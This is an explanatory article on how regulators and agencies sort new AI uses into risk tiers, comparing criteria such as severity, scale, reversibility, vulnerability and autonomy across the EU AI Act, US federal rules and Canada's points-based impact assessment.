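# Risk criteria for deciding which new AI uses deserve scrutiny

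## What does it mean to sort a new AI use by risk?

Sorting AI uses by risk means deciding how closely to examine each new use before it has a track record. An assessor, who may work for a regulator, a public agency or the company selling the system, judges a proposed use on features such as how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it, then assigns the use to a class. Uses in a high-risk class face testing or outside review, while those in the lowest-risk class usually face only the laws that apply to everybody. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law of this type. The approach came to AI from other fields. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that risk entered EU law through rules on environmental, health and safety hazards and spread from there to new technologies.

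### Many uses, few reviewers

The US federal government keeps a public inventory of its AI uses, excluding those of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the 2025 total at 3,611, up 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used a higher count for 2024 and found growth of 69%. Agencies marked 445 of the uses, about one in eight, as "high-impact", which requires them to report on testing, impact assessment and monitoring. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already running lacked some of the required information on how the agency was handling the risks. Since the start of 2025, the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly called for AI expertise.

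Europe has a similar shortage. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models for the European Commission. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. These teams watch companies and their models, while national authorities are largely responsible for checking particular uses. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of them.

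Offices of this size cannot examine every new AI use closely, so they choose which ones to examine. Without a written rule for choosing, they tend to focus on whatever is in the news.

### Three uses an assessor might face

An employer buys software that reads and ranks job applications. Any harm falls on one applicant at a time, and a rejected applicant seldom learns what part the software played. Workday, which makes personnel software, is defending a lawsuit over such tools. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that a federal court had let applicants aged 40 or over proceed as a group. The court ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss in June 2026, but as the law firm Duane Morris pointed out, this was not a final ruling on the merits, and whether the tools discriminate remains an open question.

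A companion chatbot is software that people talk to as they might to a friend. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's media, found that nearly three in four US teenagers had used one. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked about chatbots in general and found much lower figures for personal uses: 16% of teenagers had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. An assessor estimating how many children use companions must first decide what counts as using one. Common Sense Media also tested several popular companions and found "unacceptable risks" for anyone under 18, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. New York has since passed a law that, from 1 January 2027, bars companion chatbots from using a dozen defined "unsafe" features with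 minors, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

The last of the three is a personal agent with access to its owner's email and payment card. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools, accounts or other software. This one might compare flights in the morning and dispute a medical bill in the afternoon, so an assessor has no single purpose to judge. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to ask what customers will use an agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. For an agent that can email anyone and pay for anything, the list of those uses is very long.

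### What the assessor classifies, and how

Most schemes classify *AI uses*, meaning an AI system applied to a particular purpose in a particular setting. The same language model may have two uses in one company, such as polishing press releases and ranking job applicants. EU law ties classification to the "intended purpose", which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains as the purpose stated in the provider's own documentation, together with the setting in which the system is meant to run. A change of purpose makes a new use even when the software stays the same. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memorandum from the US government's personnel office, gives the example of an agency that analyses statistics on its past hiring. If somebody later uses those results in a decision about an identifiable person, that is a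 distinct use and needs its own assessment.

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm. BfR, the German federal institute for risk assessment, gives the example of a tiger, which can injure people badly but poses little risk while it is in its enclosure. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, also distinguishes the potential for harm from the likelihood of harm under specific conditions. An AI agent with a payment card is a hazard, but the financial risk is small if the card has a limit of 20 euros a month and the owner must confirm each payment.

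*Risk* also includes how large the harm would be; the AI Act defines it as a combination of probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues show that even the probability depends on which event one counts. Suppose that one conversation in ten million with a companion chatbot goes seriously wrong. The probability is negligible for any single conversation, but a service that carries 50 million conversations a year should expect about five such cases annually, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. A company and a regulator could therefore both describe this product accurately and reach opposite conclusions about it.

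A *criterion* is one feature on which the assessor judges the use, such as severity or the number of people affected. A *combination rule* turns the separate judgements into one result. The assessor might multiply probability by severity, or might judge severity first and consider probability only where the harm would be grave. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the choice of rule changes which systems count as high-risk, since multiplication can give a catastrophic but very unlikely harm a low score. The result puts the use in a *tier*, a class with duties attached, and *scrutiny* is the closer examination that the tier requires. For the applicant-ranking tool, an assessor might rate the severity of a wrongly lost job as moderate and the number of applicants affected as large. If the rule then put the tool in the "high-risk" tier, the assessor would require a bias test before the employer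 switched it on.

### Lists and general criteria

Some schemes list the uses that deserve scrutiny. An annex to the AI Act does this, with entries such as helping judges interpret the law. Lists are quick to apply, and a company can see where it will stand before it builds anything. But when a list misjudges a use nobody foresaw, it predictably rates the risk too low. Any use not on the list falls into the lowest tier, which Gasiola and colleagues describe as a residual category for everything not classed elsewhere. The use stays there until somebody amends the list, and the Commission may add a use only after an assessment finds it at least as risky as those already listed.

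Interpreting the list broadly can help a little. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes draft guidelines under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer is not enough if those uses remain feasible and foreseeable. This would cover unforeseen systems that could be used for a listed purpose, such as a personal agent that someone could use to screen job applicants, but not purposes missing from the list.

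Other schemes give the assessor a general test. US federal agencies must ask whether an AI output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on interests such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to employment. Such a test can cover uses its drafters did not foresee, but it also requires judgement, often from the organisation that wants to use the system. Under Kupor's reading, a tool that ranks applicants is generally not high-impact if an official reviews the underlying applications and could justify the result from them alone. The same tool is high-impact if officials in practice just approve the ranking.

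General criteria also miss some harms, because their drafters had particular kinds of harm in mind. The federal test, written for government agencies, is based on decisions and actions. It would be hard to apply to companion chatbots, because a companion chatbot makes no decisions about the teenager who talks to it.

In practice, the two approaches mix. The US rules also list uses, such as pre-employment screening, that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they rebut the presumption in writing. The AI Act lets providers argue that a listed system poses no significant risk in its specific application. The default is what matters for an unforeseen use, because it determines whether the use goes unexamined until someone objects or whether someone must examine it and give a reason for letting it through.

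### Consistency and validity

A scheme has *consistency* if different assessors, or one assessor at different times, put the same use in the same tier. It has *validity* if the uses in higher tiers are more harmful than those in lower tiers.

Suppose a city puts every AI use that handles more than a million records in its top risk tier and every other use in the bottom tier. The scheme is perfectly consistent, since any two clerks with the same figures will sort a use the same way. But it has almost no validity, because it puts the spam filter on the city's mail server in the top tier and a tool that advises social workers on which of 300 children to take from their parents in the bottom tier.

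Inconsistency, however, limits validity. If there are two tiers and two assessors disagree on 30% of uses, one of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 15%. A panel's average rating may still track harm quite well when its members' ratings differ, but that doesn't help a company whose file went to a single member.

Consistency is much easier to measure than validity, because it requires only comparing how two people sort the same file. Measuring validity requires knowledge of harm that may take years to appear. Scrutiny also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a top-tier use that causes no harm may always have been safe, or the review may have made it safe.

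### What errors cost

Suppose 20 of 1,000 new AI uses are seriously harmful, and a screen catches 80% of those and clears 90% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but a screen that accurate would be good.

| | Flagged for scrutiny | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not seriously harmful | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged uses, or 14%, are harmful, mainly because serious harm is rare. A random selection of 114 uses would contain about two harmful ones, so the screen does seven times better than chance. Developers of the other 98 flagged uses will still object that the hit rate is poor. The office must then examine the uses it has flagged. If it can properly examine only 50 of them and has no way of telling them apart, it will reach about seven of the 16 harmful ones.

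A stricter screen misses fewer harmful uses but requires many more reviews. Suppose it catches 95% of the harmful uses but clears only 70% of the rest. It flags 313 uses, which means 199 more reviews to find three more harmful uses. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on what one missed use does to people, which these figures don't measure.

The two errors also harm different people. When a harmless use goes into a high tier, the developer faces fees and delays, people who would have benefited wait longer, and reviewers have less time for dangerous uses. When a harmful use goes into a low tier, it first harms the people exposed to it, such as an applicant who never gets an interview or a teenager who takes bad advice, and they had no say in the classification. The developer may later be held liable in court.

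This matters because developers often classify their own products. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the interpretation of risk that suits it. A company that collects little data on harm will observe none, and one method of estimating probability may then allow it to report a risk of zero.

### Learning from past mistakes

*Misclassification* means placing an AI use in a lower or higher tier than the evidence supports, including evidence that emerged later. A change of tier does not prove misclassification. Brookings matched US federal AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label and eight that had gained one. Between the two years, the definition changed from outputs that "control or significantly influence" an outcome to outputs that are its principal basis, and agencies cited the new wording for more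 than half of the downgrades. Judging which year's label was better would require evidence about harm.

Past errors with chemicals, medicines and financial products can show which criteria fail, but anyone studying them already knows the outcomes. A reviewer who knows that a product later injured people will see a worried memo in its file as an obvious warning, even though files on products that caused no harm contain worried memos too. It is fairer to judge an assessment by what the assessor could have known at the time. If the evidence already supported a higher risk tier, the criteria failed or somebody misapplied them. If the evidence did not yet exist, stricter criteria might have changed nothing, and the remedy is more likely to be earlier testing or a scheduled reassessment.

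Famous failures are also a skewed sample. In the example above, they would come from the four harmful uses that the screen missed, since the 16 it caught may never have hurt anyone. Suppose three of those four, along with 300 of the 882 correctly cleared uses, came from companies less than two years old. Flagging every young company would then add 303 reviews to catch three harmful uses, but someone who studied only the failures would not see the 300 harmless ones. Errors in the other direction are even harder to learn from. When a review delays or stops a harmless product, no one holds an inquiry, and the people the product would have helped do not know that they lost anything.

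## Which criteria are used, and what does each measure?

Five criteria recur in schemes for AI: severity, scale, reversibility, vulnerability and autonomy. Schemes for environmental and technological risks often used longer lists. One of the fullest came from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a group of scientists who advise the German government. Ortwin Renn, a council member, and Andreas Klinke, a researcher, did most of the work on it. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) described eight criteria, and their 2002 article *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* added a ninth, on fairness.

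### The German council's nine criteria

- Extent of damage: how much harm the hazard can cause.
- Probability of occurrence: how likely that harm is.
- Incertitude: the uncertainty left over once somebody has estimated the probability, including plain ignorance.
- Ubiquity: how far the damage spreads geographically.
- Persistency: how long the damage lasts.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can restore the earlier state, for instance by replanting a forest.
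- Delay effect: how much time passes between the triggering event and the damage.
- Violation of equity: whether some people enjoy the benefits while others bear the risk.
- Potential of mobilisation: how much social conflict and public alarm the risk provokes.

These criteria could combine into a huge number of risk types, many with few or no real examples, so Klinke and Renn kept six classes and named them from Greek myth. A nuclear power station is a Sword of Damocles risk because an accident could be catastrophic, but its probability is low and fairly well known. For Cyclops risks, such as earthquakes, assessors know roughly how bad the damage could be but not how likely it is. For Pythia risks, they know neither. Pandora's Box risks, such as some long-lived chemicals, would cause widespread, lasting and irreversible damage, even if the evidence of harm is still thin. Cassandra risks,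 such as climate change, are likely and serious, but the damage comes so late that few people act on the warning. Medusa risks, such as electromagnetic fields, frighten the public much more than they worry experts.

An assessor classifies a risk by working through a decision tree of five questions. The first is whether anyone knows anything about the risk, and the later ones separate the classes by their extreme features. Starting there is sensible because a severity rating for something nobody has studied would have no evidence behind it. But the scheme leaves out small harms that add up through wide use, such as car accidents. This gap matters for software because a hiring tool that slightly worsened a million applicants' chances would fit none of the six classes well.

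Kristensen, Aven and Ford (2006), in *A new perspective on Renn and Klinke's approach to risk evaluation*, objected to the understanding of risk on which the scheme is based and proposed a different set of characteristics. They argued that a description of risk should centre on the possible consequences, expressed as observable quantities, and on the uncertainty about what those quantities will be. An observable quantity can later be checked by counting, unlike a rating of "4 out of 5 for ubiquity". One example is the number of qualified applicants a ranking tool turns away in its first year.

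Aven (2010) used diving to show how a probability alone can hide poor understanding of a risk. An analyst in the 1970s might have put the chance that an offshore diver would develop health problems over the next 30 years at 1%, because there was no strong evidence of harm at the time. Many divers later developed severe problems. On this view, uncertainty is part of every judgement about consequences, so listing it as one of nine criteria is not enough. The two camps later collaborated on *Some foundational issues related to risk governance and different types of risks* (Aven and Renn, 2020), which proposed a modified way of classifying risk problems.

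The objection is especially strong for new AI uses. A severity rating of 3 looks the same whether it is based on ten years of accident data or an afternoon's discussion.

### Severity

Severity is how bad the harm is for each person or thing affected, and is usually measured in deaths or money. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends graded scales with bands such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths. Such bands measure severity and scale together, since an accident that kills 50 people is no worse for each of them than one that kills five. The same paper warns that the choice of unit can change which risks people will accept, and contrasts lives lost with "quality of life". For example, a companion chatbot that made many teenagers lonelier would score close to zero if harm were measured in deaths.

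Definitions also differ in whether they include downstream consequences. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, defines "harm intensity" as the harmfulness of an action's direct output, regardless of context, so leaked credentials rank above a scheduling error. The severity rating in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) also counts downstream social, economic and institutional consequences. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone, the direct output is one mistaken message, but the downstream consequences may include months without a salary.

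Before launch, an assessor can test which mistakes the system makes and look up what harm similar mistakes caused when people made them. Two careful assessors with the same evidence may still disagree, because one rates the typical harm and the other the worst plausible harm. For example, a typical bad conversation with a companion chatbot wastes an evening, but the worst could contribute to a suicide.

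### Scale

Scale measures the number of people affected, the simplest unit of the five criteria. Shang and colleagues count the distinct entities that an action directly touches, so a message to one recipient is small and a message to all employees is large. They treat dependence on the affected component separately. For example, editing a company-wide email template directly changes only one file, but everyone who uses the template depends on it.

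The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a non-binding method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, builds on four established concepts: scale, scope, probability and reversibility. In human rights work, "scale" usually means how grave the harm is, and "scope" means how many people it reaches. An assessor trained in that tradition and one trained in software could mean different things by "large scale". Inconsistent terminology is a common problem in the field. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 frameworks and taxonomies, grew out of the finding that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one.

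Sales forecasts, contracts and the uptake of similar products give some evidence of scale before launch, but the assessor must also decide whom to count. Suppose five recruiters at one employer use a ranking tool on 4,000 applicants a year, and the vendor has 500 customers of that size. The assessor could correctly report five users at that employer, 4,000 applicants affected there each year, or two million applicants affected each year across the vendor's customers.

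Wide use can also make the harm to each person worse. If one employer's tool misreads a career break, the applicant can try elsewhere, but if most employers in the trade have bought the same tool, the applicant may face the same mistake at each of them.

### Reversibility

Shang and colleagues define reversibility as the extent to which someone can restore what an action has affected. A soft-deleted file is easy to recover because the system keeps it for a time after the user deletes it, but confidential information is hard to make secret again once it is public. Reversibility has no single unit. An assessor could measure the hours needed to restore the earlier state, the cost of doing so or the share of the loss that can be recovered, and these measures may rank the same uses differently.

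Some evidence of reversibility is available early. A developer can delete test records and time their recovery, or send deliberately wrong decisions through the appeals process and count how many are corrected. But these tests mostly show what the organisation can undo. An employer that discovers its tool wrongly rejected an applicant can reopen the application in a minute, so its staff might honestly call the error reversible. By then, however, someone else may have the job, and the applicant may never have learned that there was anything to appeal. A refund that arrives after ten days restores the money but doesn't help a tenant whose rent was due on the third day. An assessor therefore has to specify for whom the harm is reversible, how quickly, and with how much money and effort.

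Research on "manageability", a related idea, suggests that assessors often don't define the terms they use. Risk analysts use the word for how readily somebody can reduce or control a risk. Huseby, Abrahamsen and Røed (2023), in *Manageability of risk*, searched 11 journals and found the word in 755 places. Only four articles with the word in their title, keywords or abstract applied it to risk and defined it. A wider search found seven more sources. Some of the definitions referred to technical feasibility, time and cost, and others to the capacity of a particular firm or stakeholder. On one five-point scale a 5 meant extremely easy to manage, and on another it meant very difficult.

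### Vulnerability

Vulnerability measures how easily the people affected can be harmed and how little they can protect themselves. Shang and colleagues call it "target susceptibility" and say a minor is more susceptible than a tech-savvy adult. They also apply it to data, treating health records as more susceptible than operational logs.

Vulnerability has no natural unit, so researchers usually rely on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts typically answer a survey in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. These experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors were to 24 risks, from 1 for "not vulnerable" to 5 for "extremely vulnerable". An item counted as a consensus if at least 90% of responses fell within one point of the median.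 That is a fairly loose standard on a five-point scale, because if the median is 3, answers of 2 and 4 both count towards the consensus.

An assessor can replace part of this judgement with counting, for example by estimating what share of users will be under 18, but even that is hard before launch, as the conflicting surveys of teenagers and chatbots show. The deeper disagreement is over whether vulnerability belongs to a person or to a situation. A healthy 45-year-old engineer is not generally vulnerable, but after eight months out of work, and applying through the only portal that local employers use, that engineer has very little power to object to how the software screens a CV. An assessor who looks for children, patients and disabled people will miss this applicant, while one who looks at situations may call almost everybody vulnerable to something.

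### Autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding. Unlike the other four criteria, it describes the system's relation to its operators and doesn't directly measure harm. A thermostat, for example, is highly autonomous but raises little concern. Autonomy matters because it removes a chance to catch mistakes. Shang and colleagues therefore measure "oversight", the extent to which someone can review or intercept an action before it takes effect. In their tests of 20 models, removing that review turned 52.3% of previously safe cases into unsafe ones. In some of those cases, the agent may have acted as it did before, but nobody could stop it.

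An assessor could count the steps a system takes between approvals, or the share of its actions that need one. Design documents and permission settings provide both figures before launch. Neither figure shows whether people check the system's work before approving it. If a recruiter has 20 seconds for each ranked application, one assessor will record that the recruiter makes every decision and another that the software does. Planting some obviously wrong rankings and counting how many the recruiter catches would help show which assessor is right.

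### The factors in EU law

The EU AI Act's *Article 7* lists eleven factors that the Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk list.

| Factor | What the Commission must consider | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The intended purpose | None; it identifies the use |
| (b) | How widely people use the system or are likely to | Scale |
| (c) | The kind and amount of data, especially sensitive personal data | Severity or vulnerability |
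| (d) | How autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it | Autonomy |
| (e) | Harm already caused, or significant concerns about its likelihood | Probability |
| (f) | The intensity of the harm, and whether it could reach many people or fall mainly on one group | Severity and scale |
| (g) | How far people depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot opt out | Vulnerability |
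| (h) | An imbalance of power, or a vulnerable position in relation to the organisation using the system | Vulnerability |
| (i) | How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | Reversibility |
| (j) | The size and likelihood of the benefits | None |
| (k) | Redress and protection under existing EU law | None |

All five criteria appear in the Act, but it sets no weights or order among the factors. It treats vulnerability largely as a matter of a person's situation. Factor (h) covers age, status, authority, knowledge and economic or social circumstances, so it could include the unemployed engineer. Factor (g) considers whether people can opt out of the AI system's outcome, which the other schemes mostly leave out. A shopper can ignore product recommendations, but someone claiming a disability benefit cannot choose a different benefits office.

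The reversibility factor, factor (i), does little to separate one candidate use from another. Under this factor, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Since the Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, the answer is largely settled in advance for the harms that qualify a use for the list. The rule does prevent a provider from arguing that a wrongful refusal of benefits is harmless because a court can overturn it.

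Factor (j), which covers a system's benefits, fits oddly in this assessment because the Commission's task is to compare risks, and a system's expected good does not make its harms smaller. A tool that detects cancers early may deserve permission despite its dangers, but those dangers may still justify close testing. Using factor (j) to keep useful systems off the list confuses the decision to permit a system with the decision to scrutinize it. The people who benefit may also be different from those who are harmed, which Klinke and Renn's equity criterion was meant to show.

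Factor (k) covers the protection that existing EU law already provides. If another EU law requires strong safeguards, a high-risk label may add little. An injured person's ability to sue for damages does not count as redress under this factor.

### Counting one fact twice

Klinke and Renn noted that some of their criteria were "tightly coupled". Some of the AI criteria are too, which can inflate a rating. For example, an assessor is likely to rate permanent injuries as severe partly because they are permanent, and then give them the worst rating for reversibility for the same reason.

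Several of the EU factors rely on some of the same facts. Projected user numbers inform both (b), on how widely people use the system, and (f), on how many people it could harm. An applicant's inability to refuse an employer's software is evidence of dependence under (g) and of unequal power under (h). Health data can raise the rating under (c) and again under (f), because exposing it does more damage. Human intervention counts under (d) if it is possible before the outcome and under (i) if it is possible afterwards, and an organisation might cite the same appeals desk for both.

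Suppose an assessor rates a companion chatbot for adults at 2 out of 5 on each of severity, reversibility and vulnerability. The company then opens it to 13-year-olds, and the assessor raises all three ratings to 4. If the scheme adds up the ratings, the change in users' age has added six points to the total. Some of that increase may be justified, because a child may be easier to mislead and may also be hurt more badly, which are separate effects. But if the assessor raised the severity rating only because children are vulnerable, the total counts the same effect twice.

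Statistics can help find such overlaps. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* includes a table of correlations between its criteria, which indicates that ratings such as plausibility and likelihood capture different things. But two criteria may rise together across many uses because large systems also tend to be dangerous, without either criterion being redundant. Criteria that correlate only weakly overall may still rest on the same fact in a particular file.

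Clear definitions deal with the problem more directly. Shang and colleagues wrote theirs so that one feature of a scenario could change while the others stayed the same, and discarded any altered scenario in which AI reviewers found another change. A regulator could use a similar method to test its criteria. If its staff cannot describe two uses that differ in dependence but not in power, those two criteria probably measure the same thing. Passing this test shows only that the criteria can be separated in principle, since the features often occur together in real products.

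### What AI schemes often leave out

Probability is the most surprising gap. Shang and colleagues have no separate category for it among their six. It is half of the AI Act's definition of risk, but among the factors in Article 7 it appears only in (e), together with harm that has already happened. The evidence listed there is mainly reports and documented allegations. A new use has few or none of these, so this factor is least informative about the uses that are hardest to judge. HUDERIA includes probability, but assessors who use it face the same shortage of data.

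Article 7 does not include delay. If a companion chatbot changed how teenagers form friendships, the effect might take years to show, and a three-month trial would find nothing. An assessor who recorded the expected delay would know that a trial showing no harm was weak evidence of safety. Delay would also make the harm harder to reverse, because many more people would have used the product by the time anyone noticed.

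Persistence, which is how long a harm lasts, is easy to confuse with reversibility, which is whether it can be corrected. A false fraud flag on a benefit claimant's record is reversible because it is simple to delete. But if other agencies have copied the flag and nobody is responsible for finding the copies, it may stay in the claimant's records for a decade. An assessor who asks only whether a correction is possible will underrate this kind of harm.

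The last gap is uncertainty, the subject of Klinke and Renn's first question. Other general risk frameworks also include it. The International Risk Governance Council's framework (IRGC 2017) has a separate step for characterising the state of knowledge before the risk is evaluated. The National Academies' *Factors Hypothesized as Important in Understanding Risk* distinguishes ambiguity about the probability of harm from ambiguity about its severity. These require different evidence. If assessors know how much harm a hiring tool's mistakes do but not how often it makes them, they need test data. For a chatbot whose conversations they can count but whose effects on people they cannot determine, they need long-term studies of its users.

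None of the eleven factors in Article 7 requires the Commission to record how much anyone knows about an AI system. A system that millions of people have used for years without complaint could look the same under factor (e) as one that nobody has studied, because neither has any reports of harm.

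## How do the EU, Canada and the United States turn criteria into a risk tier?

The EU, Canada and the US federal government worry about similar harms but sort AI uses quite differently. Under EU law, the tier depends mainly on whether a use appears on a list. Canadian federal departments fill in a questionnaire and add up points. US agencies ask how far a decision rests on the system's output. The EU's AI Act applies to private companies as well as public bodies, while the other two schemes cover only government's own use of AI.

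### The EU's two routes to "high-risk"

The first route covers AI systems that are products regulated by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices, or safety components of such products. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed this route by redefining "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, functions such as convenience or performance optimisation are not safety functions. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but software that predicts which floor people want would not, unless its failure could hurt someone.

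The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the annex to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. AI that stops a factory robot from hitting a worker can still be high-risk, but the manufacturer's duties will come from the machinery rules, which the Commission must update by August 2028.

The second route is the list in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives many examples of what is and isn't covered. The list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness, but not software that scores only companies. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo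 in the passport chip is not high-risk, but the same gate would be if it also searched for that face in a criminal database.

Classification by this route depends only on the tool's intended purpose. A vendor cannot take a hiring tool off the list by having a recruiter approve each result, because the tool's purpose is still to select applicants. Splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules doesn't take it off the list either, because the European Commission treats the modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

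### The exemption that providers apply to themselves

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions. The draft guidelines interpret each condition narrowly.

- It performs a narrow procedural task. Software may sort school applications by the grade applied for, but it may not label documents as more or less useful.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed. It may flag contradictions in a finished decision, but it may not offer a substantially different one.
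- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. It may point out that a teacher's marking looks inconsistent, but a person must properly review the case before any mark changes.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment. It may find the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim, but it may not recommend what to do with that claim.

These conditions describe how directly the software affects a decision and don't measure harm. The reasoning is that a system with no material influence on a decision poses no significant risk. Once a system meets a condition, the European Commission requires no separate assessment of its risk and accepts that "certain risks might remain".

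A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve any prediction or judgement. In one example from the guidelines, a company uses software to check whether its hiring decisions are consistent with past ones. This could meet the third condition, but the software is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, even though it does not profile the applicants.

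A use listed in Annex III is high-risk if it profiles people or meets none of the four conditions. The rule uses no weights or scores. Two assessors who agree on the facts and on the meaning of "preparatory" will get the same answer.

The provider makes this assessment itself. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The EU kept the registration duty in 2026 but shortened the form. National authorities can ask for the written assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

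An understaffed authority can use the register to see which providers have claimed an exemption. But a provider that wrongly decides its system is not on the list won't claim an exemption or register the system, so the authority would have to learn of it in some other way, such as a complaint.

### Draft guidance and later deadlines

The Commission had a legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for its guidelines (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). It published a draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July, a month longer than planned, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. That version does not appear to have come out by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the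 Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from them.

The duties attached to the high-risk tier do not apply yet either. The 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reported that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out and that the rest were still in development.

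Systems already on the market are treated more leniently. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that model to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The protection a private employer's applicants get may therefore depend on when the vendor first sold the tool, which is unrelated to how much harm the tool can do.

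### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps the department has taken to manage the risk. Each answer is worth a set number of points, and answers the Secretariat considers more important are worth more. The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score.

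| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of them, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four tiers. Level I, which the Secretariat describes as having little or no impact, covers scores up to 25%. Level II ("moderate") goes up to 50%, Level III ("high") up to 75%, and Level IV ("very high") covers anything above that.

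Suppose a system has a raw score of 98, which is 58% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. It stays there whether it has 10 mitigation points or 61, which is just under the 80% mark. With 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score, which lowers it to 83.3, or 49% of the maximum, and moves the system to Level II. One more documented procedure could therefore be enough to lower the system's level.

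The weights matter even more. The questions about data carry slightly more points than the questions about impact, which cover rights, health, income, reversibility and how long the effects last. A system with the worst possible answers on both the decision and its impact would get 60 points from those two areas. With no points elsewhere, it would score 36%, or "moderate impact". A real system would get some points in other areas, but it would need about 26 from them to reach Level III.

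The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they do not know the answer. This is the opposite of the approach taken by Klinke and Renn, who began by asking whether anyone knew anything about the risk. As a result, a poorly understood system can score lower in Canada than a well-understood one with the same dangers. Departments must repeat the assessment before launch, when they should know more, and review it on a schedule afterwards. But the first assessment guides the design and the consultations, so an early gap in knowledge can mean less scrutiny at the stage when changes are easiest to make.

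### A worked example from unemployment insurance

Departments publish their results, so readers can follow a score from the first question to the last. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for the Employment Insurance programme. Officers recalculate a benefit when new information about the claim arrives. They have made about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, rising to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. For finished or dormant claims, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the "no change" cases and assign officers to the others.

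The department gave the system a raw impact score of 30. Questions about data added 18 points: four because the model uses personal information, four because the data comes from several sources, four because the system connects to other IT systems, and six from smaller items. Questions about impact added nine points. The system's role in supporting an officer added two, and seven answers added one each by rating the effects as reversible, brief, and small for rights, dignity, health, income and the environment. The type of decision added one point, and the consequences of not using the system added two.

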